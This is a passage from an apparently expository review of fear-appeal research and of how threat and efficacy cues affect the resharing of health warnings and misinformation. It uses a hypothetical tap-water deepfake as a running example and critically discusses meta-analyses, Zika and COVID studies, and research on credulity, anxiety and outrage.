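| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Effect of fear appeals | Fear appeals without efficacy |
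|---|---|---|---|
| Witte and Allen (2000) | More than 100 articles | r = 0.11 to 0.15 (d of about 0.22 to 0.30) | Weaker, but better than low threat |
| Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) | Six studies that measured behaviour | Depends on efficacy | No effect |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 248 samples, 27,372 people | d = 0.29 | d = 0.21 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) | 158 comparisons, 19,736 people | d = 0.31 | d = 0.18 without response efficacy |

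In *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, Witte and Allen found that stronger fear appeals had small positive effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Stronger appeals also produced more defensive reactions (r = 0.20), and people who reacted defensively were less likely to accept the advice. This supports the EPPM's claim that fear can lead to two competing responses.

Allen and Witte's results on efficacy fit the EPPM less well. Messages with high threat and high efficacy persuaded people most, as expected, but the interaction between threat and efficacy was not statistically significant. Messages with high threat and low efficacy also outperformed both kinds of low-threat message, which the EPPM does not predict. Allen and Witte suggest that the analysis may have included too few studies to detect an interaction, and conclude that the data support neither the additive nor the multiplicative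 view over the other. They still advise campaigners that strong fear appeals work only with equally strong efficacy messages. This advice goes further than their comparison of the four groups supports.

Peters, Ruiter and Kok, in *Threatening communication*, argued for stricter selection of studies. They accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently, in every combination, and measured behaviour rather than intentions. The six studies that qualified showed the multiplying pattern, in which threat and efficacy each affected behaviour only when the other was high.

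Tannenbaum and colleagues included far more studies and found an average effect of 0.29, which means that a typical person who received the stronger fear appeal scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was 0.43 in the 92 samples whose fear appeal included an efficacy statement and 0.21 in the 154 without one. They found no condition in which fear appeals backfired on average.

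Part of the disagreement comes from how the outcomes are analysed. Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged attitudes, intentions and behaviour into one score for each sample, although intentions are easier to change than behaviour. When they analysed the outcomes separately, messages that emphasised only severity clearly improved intentions, but their effect on behaviour could have been zero (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.42). Messages that emphasised both severity and susceptibility clearly improved both intentions and behaviour.

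The two analyses also compare different things. The comparison of 0.43 with 0.21 is mostly between separate studies, which may also differ in topic, audience and quality of writing. Peters and colleagues avoid this problem by using experiments that vary efficacy itself, which is the main reason to prefer their approach. The main objection is that six studies are a small basis for a general rule.

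A message without an efficacy statement doesn't necessarily leave people feeling helpless. A smoker who reads that cigarettes cause cancer already knows that quitting would help. The effect of 0.21 may therefore come partly from people who already knew the remedy. In the second version of the tap-water video, by contrast, the doctor explicitly rules out a remedy.

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, recorded whether each message gave positive efficacy information, negative efficacy information or none. They also separated response efficacy from self-efficacy, which Tannenbaum and colleagues had counted together. Only positive response efficacy information made a significant difference. Fear appeals that included it had an average effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for those with no information about whether the remedy worked. The average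 effect was 0.29 with positive self-efficacy information and 0.31 with no self-efficacy information.

Across 19 comparisons from experiments that varied efficacy within frightening messages, adding response efficacy alone raised intentions and behaviour by 0.73. Adding both response efficacy and self-efficacy raised them by 0.81, a difference well within the margin of error. On this evidence, telling people that a filter removes a contaminant would do more to sell filters than telling them it is easy to fit.

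Self-efficacy may still be important. Of the 84 manuscripts that Bigsby and Albarracín analysed, only Wurtele and Maddux's varied self-efficacy independently of response efficacy. People may also have already felt able to perform most of the recommended actions. Self-efficacy might matter more if the doctor told viewers to replace their pipes.

The dispute continued in 2018, when Kok, Peters and colleagues argued that fear appeals work only in rare cases. Their article drew at least seven published commentaries, according to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*. New studies have done little to settle whether fear appeals change behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, 42 of them published between 2020 and 2024, and found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the 54 measured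 behaviour, and it found no difference in how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

In the tap-water video, a frightening claim would probably make viewers somewhat more willing to act, and a believable remedy would probably make them more willing still. It is much less certain that the frightening claim alone would change what they do.

### How well has anyone tested the EPPM?

A fear appeal can persuade people without working the way the EPPM describes. In a 2012 review of the model's 12 propositions, Popova found that researchers had never explicitly tested a few of them and that none had received unequivocal support. She also found that studies defined some of the model's concepts inconsistently, and she questioned how the model treats time, thresholds and the audience's state before the message arrives. For example, a viewer who read about kidney disease this morning may already be frightened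 before the doctor speaks.

Later work has filled some of these gaps but has not refuted the criticism. Tannenbaum and colleagues agreed with Popova that researchers had neglected the mechanisms behind fear appeals. Only 71 of their 248 samples included a measure of fear. In those samples, the stronger messages caused much more fear (d = 1.00), but in most studies researchers had assumed this without measuring it. A message can also cause anger or disgust, and either could account for some of the message's effect.

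The critical point remains especially uncertain. Tannenbaum and colleagues looked for a downturn at high levels of fear in the 21 samples that compared at least three levels. High-fear messages did no better or worse than moderate ones (d = −0.05, confidence interval −0.34 to 0.24). That counts against the old idea that too much fear generally backfires. It is a weaker test of the EPPM, which predicts a downturn only for people whose efficacy is too low for the threat they perceive.

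Comparing groups may also hide what happens within a person. Bigsby and Albarracín point to studies by Meczkowski, Dillard and Shen (2016) and Shen (2017), which found a curved relationship between fear and persuasion when they followed the same people over time. Too few studies have used this design to allow a meta-analysis.

Bigsby and Albarracín also tested Popova's warning that a message could backfire if it tells people both that they can't act and that acting wouldn't work. Only eight of their comparisons used such a message, perhaps because researchers consider it unethical to make people feel helpless. The result was not significant, so the version of the tap-water video that most clearly tests fear control has the least evidence behind it.

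Most of this research also differs from seeing a deepfake on a phone. Participants usually have to read or watch the message, whereas someone scrolling through a feed can skip it at once. Tannenbaum and colleagues' participants were about 23 years old on average. Written messages had a larger average effect than those with pictures or video (0.36 against 0.20), but the confidence intervals overlapped, so the format may have made no difference.

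### Protecting yourself and passing a warning on

Rogers and Witte tried to explain why people do or do not protect themselves, and the meta-analyses measure attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the danger or its remedy. Resharing is a different behaviour, since someone who sees a video warning about tap water can fit a filter without sharing the video, or share it and keep drinking from the tap.

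The first step of the EPPM shows why the theory can't simply be extended to sharing. Someone who lives in another city is not susceptible to the contaminant, so the model predicts that she will lose interest. But she may have a brother in the affected city and forward the video to him with one tap, which adds a share to the cascade.

The vaccination review treats word of mouth as an outcome separate from attitudes and intentions, and reports that fear appeals generally increased it. To predict how far the tap-water video will spread, researchers need the probability that a viewer reshares it, and they can't work that out from the number of viewers who buy a filter.

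## How threat and efficacy cues affect sharing: the measurements

Researchers usually test whether warnings and remedies make people reshare a post by collecting real posts, recording which cues each one contains and comparing how often people reshared them. A cue is any wording that conveys part of a threat or efficacy appeal, such as "it is in this city's supply". Most of the evidence comes from accurate posts by health agencies. The most direct tests on false posts come from the Zika epidemic of 2015 and 2016, and their results on threat cues conflict.

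### Coding the posts

Researchers first write a codebook that defines each cue and gives examples. Two people then read the same posts separately and mark each cue as present or absent. If they agree often enough, they divide the remaining posts between them.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cancer-Prevention Messages on Chinese Social Media*, coded 4,545 Weibo posts about preventing cancer for severity and susceptibility cues. Calling skin cancer a major cause of death among young women counted as a severity cue, and saying that people in Jiangsu Province were more likely to get oesophageal cancer counted as a susceptibility cue. Agreement between coders was 0.87 for severity and 0.90 for susceptibility, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

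Shi and colleagues put response efficacy and self-efficacy in one category because a sentence like "avoiding UV exposure reduces the risk of skin cancer" includes both an action people can take and its benefit. About 80% of the posts included ways individuals could prevent cancer, but only 2.8% described its severity, and just 42 posts contained both severity and susceptibility. Even a sample of thousands may therefore include few complete threat appeals.

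### Reading a negative binomial model

The next step is a regression, which estimates how the number of reshares differs between posts with and without a cue when their other measured features are the same. A simple version looks like this:

ln(expected reshares) = a + b₁ × threat cue + b₂ × efficacy cue + controls

Each cue is coded 1 if the post contains it and 0 if it doesn't. The controls are other features that affect sharing, such as the number of followers. *The “Parallel Pandemic” in the Context of China*, a study of rumours and corrections on Weibo, controls for a post's length, hashtags, links, and images or video.

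Because the equation predicts a logarithm, adding b to the right-hand side multiplies the expected number of reshares by exp(b). The proportional change is therefore

Change in reshares = exp(b) − 1

A b of 0.15 means 16% more reshares, 0.69 means twice as many and −0.69 means half as many. Many papers instead report exp(b), which they call an incidence rate ratio. *Why Do Citizens Share COVID-19 Fact-Checks Posted by Chinese Government Social Media*, for example, gives a ratio of 2.65 for one communication strategy compared with another, which means 165% more shares.

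The model is called negative binomial after the distribution it assumes for the counts. The simplest distribution for counts, the Poisson, requires the variance to equal the mean, and reshare counts are far more uneven than that. In *Impact of Social Reference Cues on Misinformation Sharing on Social Media*, participants liked or retweeted an average of 1.54 false tweets each, with a variance of 11.74. The negative binomial distribution allows for this with an extra parameter, k:

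Variance = mean + k × mean²

The dispersion parameter k is about 4.3 here. A Poisson distribution with the same mean would have 21% of participants sharing nothing, while a negative binomial distribution with this mean and variance would have 62%. An ordinary Poisson model of such data would give standard errors that are too small, so a researcher could mistake chance differences for real effects.

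The coefficient describes the whole cascade, not one viewer's decision. Suppose again that a more alarming first sentence makes viewers of the tap-water video 15% more likely to reshare it, which raises R from 0.6 to 0.69. The expected number of reshares, excluding the original post, then rises 48%, from 1.5 to 2.23. A negative binomial model would estimate b at about 0.39, and reading that as the change in each viewer's willingness to reshare would overstate that change threefold.

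### Accurate warnings from health agencies

In *Retweeting Risk Communication*, Vos, Sutton and colleagues (2018) collected 1,409 tweets that US public health agencies posted in August 2016 about Zika, a mainly mosquito-borne virus that can cause birth defects. They coded the tweets for parts of the EPPM and used a negative binomial model that controlled for the agency's account, the network around it and how much attention Zika was getting. Tweets with information about severity or efficacy were retweeted more often.

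Another analysis examined 425 tweets that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) posted over 17 weeks, measuring what readers perceived instead of what the tweets claimed. It also reconstructed each tweet's cascade. Tweets that gave readers a stronger sense of efficacy got more retweets. Tweets that made readers feel more susceptible had higher structural virality, meaning they passed through longer chains of people.

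This suggests that mentioning a remedy might get a post more retweets, while mentioning a personal risk might carry it beyond the original account's followers. But larger cascades usually have higher structural virality too, so comparing cascades of the same size, as Juul and Ugander did for true and false news, would be a stronger test.

Facebook posts by the World Health Organization (WHO) showed the opposite result for threat. Wang, Mao and Yao (2024), in *Evaluating the World Health Organization's health promotion strategies*, analysed 670 posts about COVID-19 from 2020. They used the health belief model, an older theory that also includes severity, susceptibility and self-efficacy. They ranked all the posts by a measure such as shares and tested whether posts with a cue tended to rank higher or lower, rather than running a regression.

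Their results can be converted into the chance that a randomly chosen post with a cue got more shares than a randomly chosen post without it, where 50% means no difference. The chance was 42% for susceptibility and 39% for severity, so posts with either cue tended to get fewer shares. They also tended to get more comments (62% and 63%) and more "angry" reactions (65% and 66%). Posts with information that could increase self-efficacy showed no detectable difference in shares (49%), but they got fewer comments and likes.

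Wang and colleagues conclude that people were inclined to pass on information about the severity of COVID-19, but their own share counts show the reverse. The anger is also hard to interpret, because people may have been angry at the virus, the WHO or governments.

The test did not adjust for other features of the posts, such as their format. Videos received far more comments and angry reactions than images. If the WHO's posts about susceptibility were more often videos, format could explain some of the comments and anger. Format is less likely to explain why those posts got fewer shares, since videos and images ranked about equally on shares.

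If Facebook's ranking rewarded the extra comments, these warnings may still have reached many viewers despite getting fewer shares.

### Experiments on willingness to share

Zhang and Zhou (2020), in *Sharing health risk messages on social media*, showed mock CDC Facebook posts to 214 American Facebook users. Everyone read one post about listeriosis, a food-borne infection, and one about digital eye strain. The researchers randomly assigned people to versions with high or low threat and high or low efficacy, so differences in the posts' subjects or audiences can't explain the results.

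The high-threat posts reported higher rates of illness, described worse symptoms and included a photograph of a sufferer. The low-threat post about listeriosis showed a plate of salad instead. The high-efficacy posts gave simple, proven ways to prevent the problem, while the low-efficacy posts left these out and attributed the risk to things people couldn't control.

High threat raised the intention to share by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.37. This coefficient comes from an ordinary linear regression, so it is already in scale points and the exp(b) formula doesn't apply. Average intention was about 3 out of 7, so most people were not keen to share either post.

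Efficacy had no significant direct effect on the intention to share (−0.11), but it raised willingness to follow the advice by 0.56 points. Each extra point of willingness was associated with a 0.49-point higher intention to share, which gives an indirect effect of 0.27 (0.56 × 0.49). In the tap-water case, the promise of an easy filter could persuade some viewers to buy the filter, and they might then recommend it to friends, even if the promise doesn't directly make them share the video.

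The indirect effect was clear only for people who reported thinking about the posts at least moderately carefully. It was 0.40 for the most careful group and 0.13 for the least careful, though the latter estimate was not distinguishable from zero. The effect may be weaker in a feed that people skim, but the difference between careful and careless readers was not statistically significant. The evidence for the second step, from willingness to follow the advice to sharing, is weaker than for the first because Zhang and Zhou did not randomly assign willingness. Someone who is generally enthusiastic about health tips may both follow them and share them.

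The estimate for threat has a similar limitation. Zhang and Zhou's regression held fear and willingness to follow the advice constant, although a threatening post can change both. The 0.41 estimate therefore leaves out any sharing that the post caused by frightening people. Each additional point of fear was associated with 0.19 points more sharing.

The experiment did not test a message that left readers feeling unable to act, because even people who read the low-efficacy posts rated efficacy at about 4.9 out of 7. They presumably already knew how to wash a salad or look away from a screen.

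The result for threat may not extend to recommending a remedy. Luo, Zhang and Jin (2023), in *Recommending Breast Cancer Screening to My Mum*, asked 269 female students in China how likely they were to recommend screening to their mothers after reading an online article. A high threat made readers more involved in the article but no more willing to recommend screening. The most favourable combination was low threat, high efficacy and a counter that showed 1,003 shares instead of three. Willingness averaged 4.4 out of 5, which left little room for any message to increase it.

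### False posts about Zika

In *Fake News Sharing*, Valecha, Srinivasan and colleagues (2021) tested how threat and coping cues affect the sharing of false news about Zika on Twitter. Because earlier health research had found that threats and ways of coping with them both lead people to seek and share information, they argued that the same cues would make false news seem worth sharing. They distinguished four kinds of cue: threat and severity cues, which describe the dangerous situation, and protection and fear cues, which describe how people respond to it.

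Threat cues and protection cues both had significant positive effects on sharing. Severity and fear cues were not among the significant effects they reported.

The tap-water video illustrates these categories. "There is a contaminant in tap water" is roughly a threat cue, "destroys your kidneys" a severity cue and "This filter takes it out" a protection cue. The video has no fear cue, but it would have one if the doctor added that he was afraid to let his own children drink the water. Based on these results, mentioning the contaminant and mentioning the filter should each be associated with more sharing.

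In the EPPM, severity is one part of threat, but *Fake News Sharing* treats the two as separate cues. Its positive result for threat therefore doesn't show that false posts spread further when they describe more serious harm. Severity may still matter, because words about a threat and words about its consequences often appear together, so a regression can't easily separate their effects.

Protection cues are also broader than efficacy appeals. "Protect your family from Zika" mentions protection without claiming that any measure works or that the reader can carry it out. Still, the result for protection cues is the closest evidence on whether mentioning a remedy helps a false post spread, and it agrees with what Vos and colleagues found for accurate posts about Zika, also on Twitter. But it is an association in existing posts, and people who wrote about protection may have differed in other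 ways from people who didn't.

An earlier paper by some of the same researchers found the opposite for threat. In *The Effect of Threat and Proximity on Cyber-Rumor Sharing*, Valecha, Volety and colleagues (2020) collected 155,589 tweets with Zika hashtags and selected 45,500 that resembled one of seven known rumours. These included claims that a larvicide, a chemical that kills mosquito larvae, was causing birth defects through drinking water and that Americans were immune to the virus.

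Tweets with a threat appeal got about 26.5% fewer retweets than comparable tweets without one, although the researchers had expected threat appeals to increase retweets. This estimate comes from a negative binomial model, which gave a coefficient of −0.308 (exp(−0.308) ≈ 0.735) with a standard error of 0.056. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 18% to 34% fewer retweets, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

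The way they identified threat is a more likely one. They trained Word2Vec, a program that learns which words appear in similar contexts, and used it to find words associated with threat. They give "vector", "bacteriophage", "virus" and "arbovirus" as examples. They then classified each tweet as containing a threat appeal or not, based on the density of these words.

These are technical words, and they can appear in tweets that don't warn of a threat. "Americans are immune to the Zika virus" contains "virus" but is reassuring. "Larvicide in drinking water causes birth defects" is a threat appeal but contains none of the four example words. If tweets like these were common, the coefficient would partly reflect people retweeting technical language less, rather than ignoring threats.

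The method of finding rumours could also include tweets that were not false. The researchers used Jaccard matching, which divides the number of words two texts share by the total number of different words across both. The correction "No, Americans are not immune to the Zika virus" shares seven words with the rumour, out of nine different words in total, so it scores 0.78 even though it contradicts the rumour. One of the paper's example tweets celebrates Zika funding and thanks colleagues, and doesn't resemble any of the seven rumours.

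Another reason for caution is that the model may not have adjusted well for audience size. Its estimate for followers implies that doubling an account's followers would raise retweets by only about 0.5%, which is surprisingly little, since followers are the people most likely to see a tweet.

*Fake News Sharing* is therefore better evidence on threat in false posts, mainly because it separates four kinds of cue, while the earlier paper uses one broad word list. Its advantage is limited because both papers studied Zika on Twitter and some of the same people worked on both. Neither result shows how people respond to false warnings on other subjects.

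### Short video

There is less evidence on short video. *Post Birth Control Syndrome Narratives on TikTok* (Pfender and Fowler, 2025) used the EPPM to code the top 100 TikTok videos with the hashtag #postbirthcontrolsyndrome on 13 May 2024. The videos attribute problems such as acne and hair loss to stopping hormonal contraception. Doctors do not recognise the syndrome as a diagnosis, but some of the symptoms people describe may be real, so the sample does not consist only of false content.

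Pfender and Fowler coded negative side effects as fear appeals and found them in 84 videos. Only 36 offered a way to manage the symptoms, such as taking vitamins. The median number of saves was about 720 for these 36 and about 204 for the others, a statistically significant difference. Severity, susceptibility and side effects made no significant difference to likes, comments or saves.

The paper's abstract says that videos describing severe symptoms received more comments, but the difference in medians (65 versus 57) could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44). The paper also reports a total of 21 such videos, while its figures for each type of creator add up to 65, so its results on severity deserve little weight.

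Saves don't measure sharing, because someone may save the tap-water video to find the name of the filter later without showing the video to anybody. The sample also contains only videos that TikTok listed at the top, most of which had already succeeded. If frightening videos either do very well or disappear, a study of the top 100 would miss the ones that disappeared.

### Why the results disagree

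The table shows the main results. "True" means that the posts came from an official health agency, not that anyone checked every statement in them.

| Study | Cue | Outcome | True or false content | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vos and colleagues | Severity; efficacy | Retweets | True | More |
| CDC tweets | Perceived efficacy | Retweets | True | More |
| CDC tweets | Perceived susceptibility | Structural virality | True | Higher |
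| Wang and colleagues | Susceptibility; severity | Shares | True | Fewer |
| Wang and colleagues | Susceptibility; severity | Comments and anger | True | More |
| Wang and colleagues | Self-efficacy | Shares | True | No clear difference |
| Zhang and Zhou | High threat | Intention to share | Mock official posts | Higher |
| Zhang and Zhou | High efficacy | Intention to share | Mock official posts | Higher only indirectly |
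| *Fake News Sharing* | Threat; protection | Sharing | False | More |
| *The Effect of Threat and Proximity on Cyber-Rumor Sharing* | Threat words | Retweets | Mostly rumours | Fewer |
| Pfender and Fowler | Ways to manage symptoms | Saves | Unrecognised diagnosis | More |
| Pfender and Fowler | Severity; susceptibility; side effects | Likes, comments, saves | Unrecognised diagnosis | No clear difference |

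The results are more consistent for remedies than for threats. Remedies were usually associated with more sharing or saving, and none of these studies found that they significantly reduced sharing. Threats were associated with more sharing in some studies and less in others.

Some of the disagreement arises because studies use "threat" and "efficacy" to mean different things. Vos and colleagues used "threat" to mean a statement about severity, Zhang and Zhou used it for a combination of statistics, adjectives and photographs, and the earlier Zika paper used it for a list of technical terms. The meaning of "efficacy" also varies. In *Factors Driving the Popularity and Virality of COVID-19 Vaccine Discourse on Twitter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) sorted 501,531 tweets into topics by computer and found that a topic they called "vaccine efficacy and rollout" had a relatively large positive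 effect on retweets. But the most common words in that topic include "death", "risk" and "variant", so it covers threats as well as remedies.

Wu (2025), in *Unraveling the Retweet Dynamics of COVID-19 Vaccines on Twitter*, found that perceived risks and benefits both influenced retweets, and that stories about high benefits got more retweets than stories about low risk. In posts about vaccines, "risk" can mean the danger of the disease or the danger of the injection, so readers can't treat the second result as evidence on threat appeals without knowing which danger each story described.

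The sender may also change how people respond. By mid-2020, most of the WHO's followers had already heard that COVID-19 was dangerous, so another official reminder gave them little reason to tell their friends. A warning about a contaminant they had never heard of would be news. Official accounts also avoid extreme claims, so their posts show the effect of moving from a mild warning to a somewhat stronger one, while deepfake makers can make claims as extreme as they like.

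Intending to share a post also differs from sharing it. Zhang and Zhou's participants had to read two posts of about 200 words each and answer questions, and they shared nothing with real friends. On Twitter, a threatening post has to hold people's attention before they decide whether to share it publicly under their own names. Some people may say they would share a frightening warning but hesitate when their colleagues would see it. The experiment measures how a cue affects people who have read the post, while a retweet count also depends on how many people saw it.

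Confounding is the most serious problem for the studies of real posts. It occurs when another factor affects both whether a post contains a cue and how much it is shared. Suppose that 100 posts about tap water come from small accounts and get one reshare each, while another 100 come from large accounts and get ten each. Threat cues have no effect on sharing, but they appear in 80 of the small accounts' posts and 20 of the large accounts' posts. Posts with a threat cue would then average 2.8 reshares and posts without one 8.2. A researcher who ignored account size would conclude that threat cues reduce sharing by 66%.

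Controlling for followers solves this problem, but topic can cause the same error. The earlier Zika model did not control for which of the seven rumours a tweet repeated. If the larvicide rumour spread widely because it blamed somebody for the birth defects, and tweets about it seldom used words like "virus", threat words would appear to reduce sharing.

Place and time matter as well. In the same data, doubling a tweet's distance from Brazil, the centre of the epidemic, was associated with about 11% fewer retweets. Tweets from closer to Brazil were also more likely to contain threat words. The researchers included distance in their model, so it doesn't explain their result, but a study that left it out would attribute some of the effect of distance to threat words. *Misinformation Sharing on Twitter during Zika* also examines distance from the crisis in space, time or between people.

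All the WHO posts came from one page, so differences between accounts can't explain why some were shared more than others, but differences in timing could. If the WHO emphasised susceptibility more in months when people were tired of the subject, those posts would have got fewer shares regardless of their wording. To isolate the effect of wording, a researcher would have to post versions of the same warning at the same time to randomly chosen audiences and count the actual reshares, which none of these studies did.

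## Why people pass on false warnings

The customer's sister might forward the tap-water video to protect her family, look well informed, calm her own nerves or shame the water company. She might also forward most things without much thought. A reshare count can't show which explanation is right, because each could produce the same number of shares. Habit and inattention could spread any false post, while the other explanations give warnings an advantage.

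### Caution

Believing a false warning often does less harm than ignoring a true one. Suppose the filter costs $40 and gives full protection, kidney damage would be as bad for a viewer as losing $20,000, and the viewer thinks there is a 1% chance the doctor is right.

| Choice | Cost if the warning is true | Cost if it is false | Average cost at a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the filter | $40 | $40 | $40 |
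| Ignore the warning | $20,000 | $0 | $200 |

Buying the filter is the cheaper choice whenever

probability that the warning is true > cost of the precaution ÷ cost of the harm

Here the threshold is 40/20,000, or 0.2%, so a viewer who is 99% sure that the doctor is a fraud should still buy a filter. The sister gives up even less by forwarding the video, since it takes one tap and her relatives pay for their own filters. The threshold is usually higher for good news. If a video promises a $40 refund that takes $20 worth of time to claim, it should interest only viewers who think it is at least 50% likely to be real.

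In *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014) argue that natural selection has made people believe claims about hazards more readily than claims about benefits, a tendency they call negatively biased credulity. They compare it to a smoke detector, which manufacturers set to go off too easily because an undetected fire can kill, while a false alarm is only a nuisance.

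The threshold is low because the stakes are large, whether the news is good or bad. A rumour about a $20,000 grant with a $40 application fee has the same threshold as the tap-water video. Fessler and colleagues claim only that the stakes were lopsided more consistently for hazards than for benefits in the environments where humans evolved. The advantage of caution disappears when too many warnings are false. If one warning in 1,000 is true, buying a $40 remedy each time avoids an average loss of only $20.

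To test for the bias, Fessler and colleagues wrote two versions of ten facts, one stressing a hazard and the other a benefit, much as one could say that a filter fails in 5% of homes or works in 95%. They told 202 American volunteers that the statements came from the news and asked how likely each was to be true. Hazard versions scored 4.74 out of 7 and benefit versions 4.34, a gap of about half a standard deviation. The gap was almost the same in their second study of 977 people (4.59 against 4.16), and Benjamin Hilbig had already found a similar one in Germany. People who saw the world as dangerous showed the bias more strongly, but the relationship was very weak (a standardised coefficient of 0.08).

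These experiments measured belief, not sharing. To study which beliefs survive being passed on, *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs* examines 220 popular urban legends from the internet. Seven students judged whether each legend described a hazard, a benefit, both or neither. They found a hazard in 78% of judgements and a benefit in 24%. The gap was smaller for 219 supernatural beliefs from 60 cultures, at 62% and 42%.

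Stories about dangers may outnumber stories about windfalls because people prefer to pass on warnings, or because people invent more stories about dangers in the first place. Telling these explanations apart would require a record of the stories that died out, which nobody collected.

### Reputation

Giving a warning may raise a person's standing. Boyer and Parren (2015), in *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence*, showed people two nearly identical descriptions of a product or trip, side by side, and asked which writer seemed more competent. One description of an Amazon trek mentioned leeches that can cause deep burns, while the other mentioned colourful birds. Of 111 participants, 73% chose the writer who mentioned the leeches and 22% chose the other. More people also chose the writer who gave the warning when the descriptions were of a computer program that might damage a hard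 disk (69% to 26%) and a stew that turns bitter if it simmers too long (56% to 41%).

Boyer and Parren compared these figures with a chance level of one in three, because participants could also answer "don't know". Hardly anyone did, so an even split between the two writers is a fairer benchmark. The results for the trek and the computer program are clearly above that, but the result for the stew could be due to chance. That may be because bitter stew isn't much of a threat.

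A general preference for negative information doesn't explain the effect. When the rival description contained something unpleasant but harmless, such as a confusing manual, people still preferred the writer who mentioned a danger, by similar margins. In another study, this preference appeared for a washing machine that could ruin delicate fabrics (67%), but not for two products whose "threat" and "negative" versions had seemed about equally dangerous in a pre-test.

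The effect depends on contrast. When participants rated the usefulness of descriptions one at a time, the first scored about the same with a threat (5.4 out of 7) as without (5.5). The threatening description scored higher only when it came second. The tap-water doctor would therefore gain most among viewers who had just read a bland reassurance from the water company. Participants also judged the writer who mentioned a danger to be less pleasant, so the sister's family might think she is knowledgeable but not like her more.

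She could lose that reputation if someone shows that her warning is false. But Boyer and Parren suggest that people rarely test claims about danger. A relative who installs the filter and stays healthy cannot tell that the water was already safe.

In *Origins of sinister rumors* (2018), Timothy Blaine and Pascal Boyer tested what people choose to pass on. According to the American Council on Science and Health (ACSH), participants read eight sentences about a product such as hair dye, of which two described a threat, two described a drawback, and four were neutral. A group of 25 people each chose seven sentences to share, the next 25 chose six of those, and so on for five rounds. People kept the threats most often, even when they were described as rare or as having a 2% risk. In a version that also included benefits with a 95% chance of occurring, threats still came first, but the benefits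 were a close second.

Participants also asked for details about unlikely threats more often (63% of the time) than about drawbacks (38%) or likely benefits (34%). Asking for information doesn't make anyone look competent, so reputation can't be the whole explanation. Caution fits this result better, and Blaine and Boyer also doubted that reputation was the only cause.

Participants in the chains had to pass something on, whereas most people who see a post online share nothing. The chains therefore show which sentences people choose once they have decided to share, but not whether a threat makes them share.

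### Anxiety

In the 1940s the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman proposed that rumours thrive when a subject is important and the facts are unclear. Ralph Rosnow later added emotion to this account, arguing that anxious, uncertain people exchange rumours to make sense of their situation. On this view the sister forwards the video partly for her own sake, perhaps hoping that someone will reassure her.

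In *The effect of state anxiety on rumor transmission*, Walker and Beckerle (1987) asked 24 students to retake an exam orally. While they waited, half watched a classmate fail, to make them anxious, and the other half looked over easy sample questions. The anxious students repeated rumours more eagerly. With 12 people in each group, though, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large effect.

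Rumour researchers also distinguish dread rumours, which predict bad outcomes, from wish rumours, which predict good ones. *The virulence of dread rumors* (Walker and Blaine, 1991) compared the two in a field experiment. In a summary of such research, Fessler and colleagues report that rumours of bad events spread faster and more widely than rumours of good events, even when both are equally important and believable. Either anxiety or caution could explain this difference.

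A better test is whether anxiety people already feel makes them share more, since the expected harm from ignoring a warning doesn't depend on mood. The evidence for this is weaker. In *A Multilevel Analysis of Rumor Transmission*, Pezzo and Beckstead note that earlier studies had generally linked transmission to anxiety about the rumour itself, but that results for anxiety about the wider situation were less consistent. In *The sky is falling*, Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues had 92 chains of four people retell a story. Bad events survived better than good ones, and ambiguous events became more negative with each retelling. The researchers had expected higher anxiety to strengthen this pattern, but it did not.

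Anxiety may also lead people to share false warnings by making the warnings more believable to them. *Factors Influencing Rumour Re-Spreading in a Public Health Crisis* attributes part of anxiety's effect on sharing to this, based on a study of middle-aged and older people in China and a COVID-19 rumour about rinsing the mouth with salt water.

Studies of real platforms disagree about whether fear helps posts spread. *Online propagation of emotions* found that, among the tweets about celebrity suicides, those expressing fear spread weakly, those expressing disgust spread most, and those expressing anger spread fast but briefly. The paper also cites a study of Twitter rumours by Pröllochs and colleagues, in which anger was associated with more reshares than fear was, and one by Berger and Milkman, in which *New York Times* articles that evoked anxiety were more likely to go viral. The results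 may conflict partly because the studies measured different things. A tweet can express fear without frightening its readers, and a doctor can terrify people while speaking calmly. A celebrity's death also doesn't put most readers in danger.

### Outrage and group conflict

A warning often includes someone to blame. Rumour researchers call stories that stir up hatred of another group "wedge-driving" rumours. *The "Parallel Pandemic" in the Context of China* describes them as particularly prominent in crises, when threatened people act on their anxiety by denigrating others. The tap-water script has no villain, but it would have one if the doctor added that the water company had known for years.

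That line would invite moral outrage, a mixture of anger and disgust at a perceived wrong. McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024) studied outrage in *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, using more than a million Facebook links, 44,529 tweets and two experiments. They classified links by the quality of the website and did not check each article. On Twitter, the odds that a reply contained outrage were on average 1.86 times as high for links to misinformation sites as for links to trustworthy ones. The difference remained when they compared links posted by the same users.

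Content that drew more outrage was also shared more. On Facebook, links with more "angry" reactions had more shares, and this relationship was slightly stronger for misinformation in all three datasets. On Twitter, the relationship between outrage and sharing was stronger for misinformation in two datasets and for trustworthy news in the third. These associations don't establish that outrage caused the sharing. A post that spreads widely has more viewers who can react angrily, although the Facebook result held when the researchers controlled for audience size.

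One of the experiments avoids that problem. McLoughlin and colleagues showed 730 Americans true and false headlines chosen to provoke either high or low outrage. People were more willing to share the high-outrage headlines, whether true or false (by 0.25 on the model's scale, with a confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.40). Outrage therefore helps false posts about as much as true ones. False posts gain an overall advantage from outrage only if they provoke it more often, as the observational data suggest they do.

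Angry people may share a claim to take a moral stand or show loyalty to a group, and neither purpose requires the claim to be true. McLoughlin and colleagues suggest that people caught sharing a falsehood can defend themselves by saying it would be outrageous if true. *A "Need for Chaos" and the Sharing of Hostile Political Rumors* describes people with a harsher motive, who share hostile rumours because they expect the rumours to mobilise others against elites they dislike.

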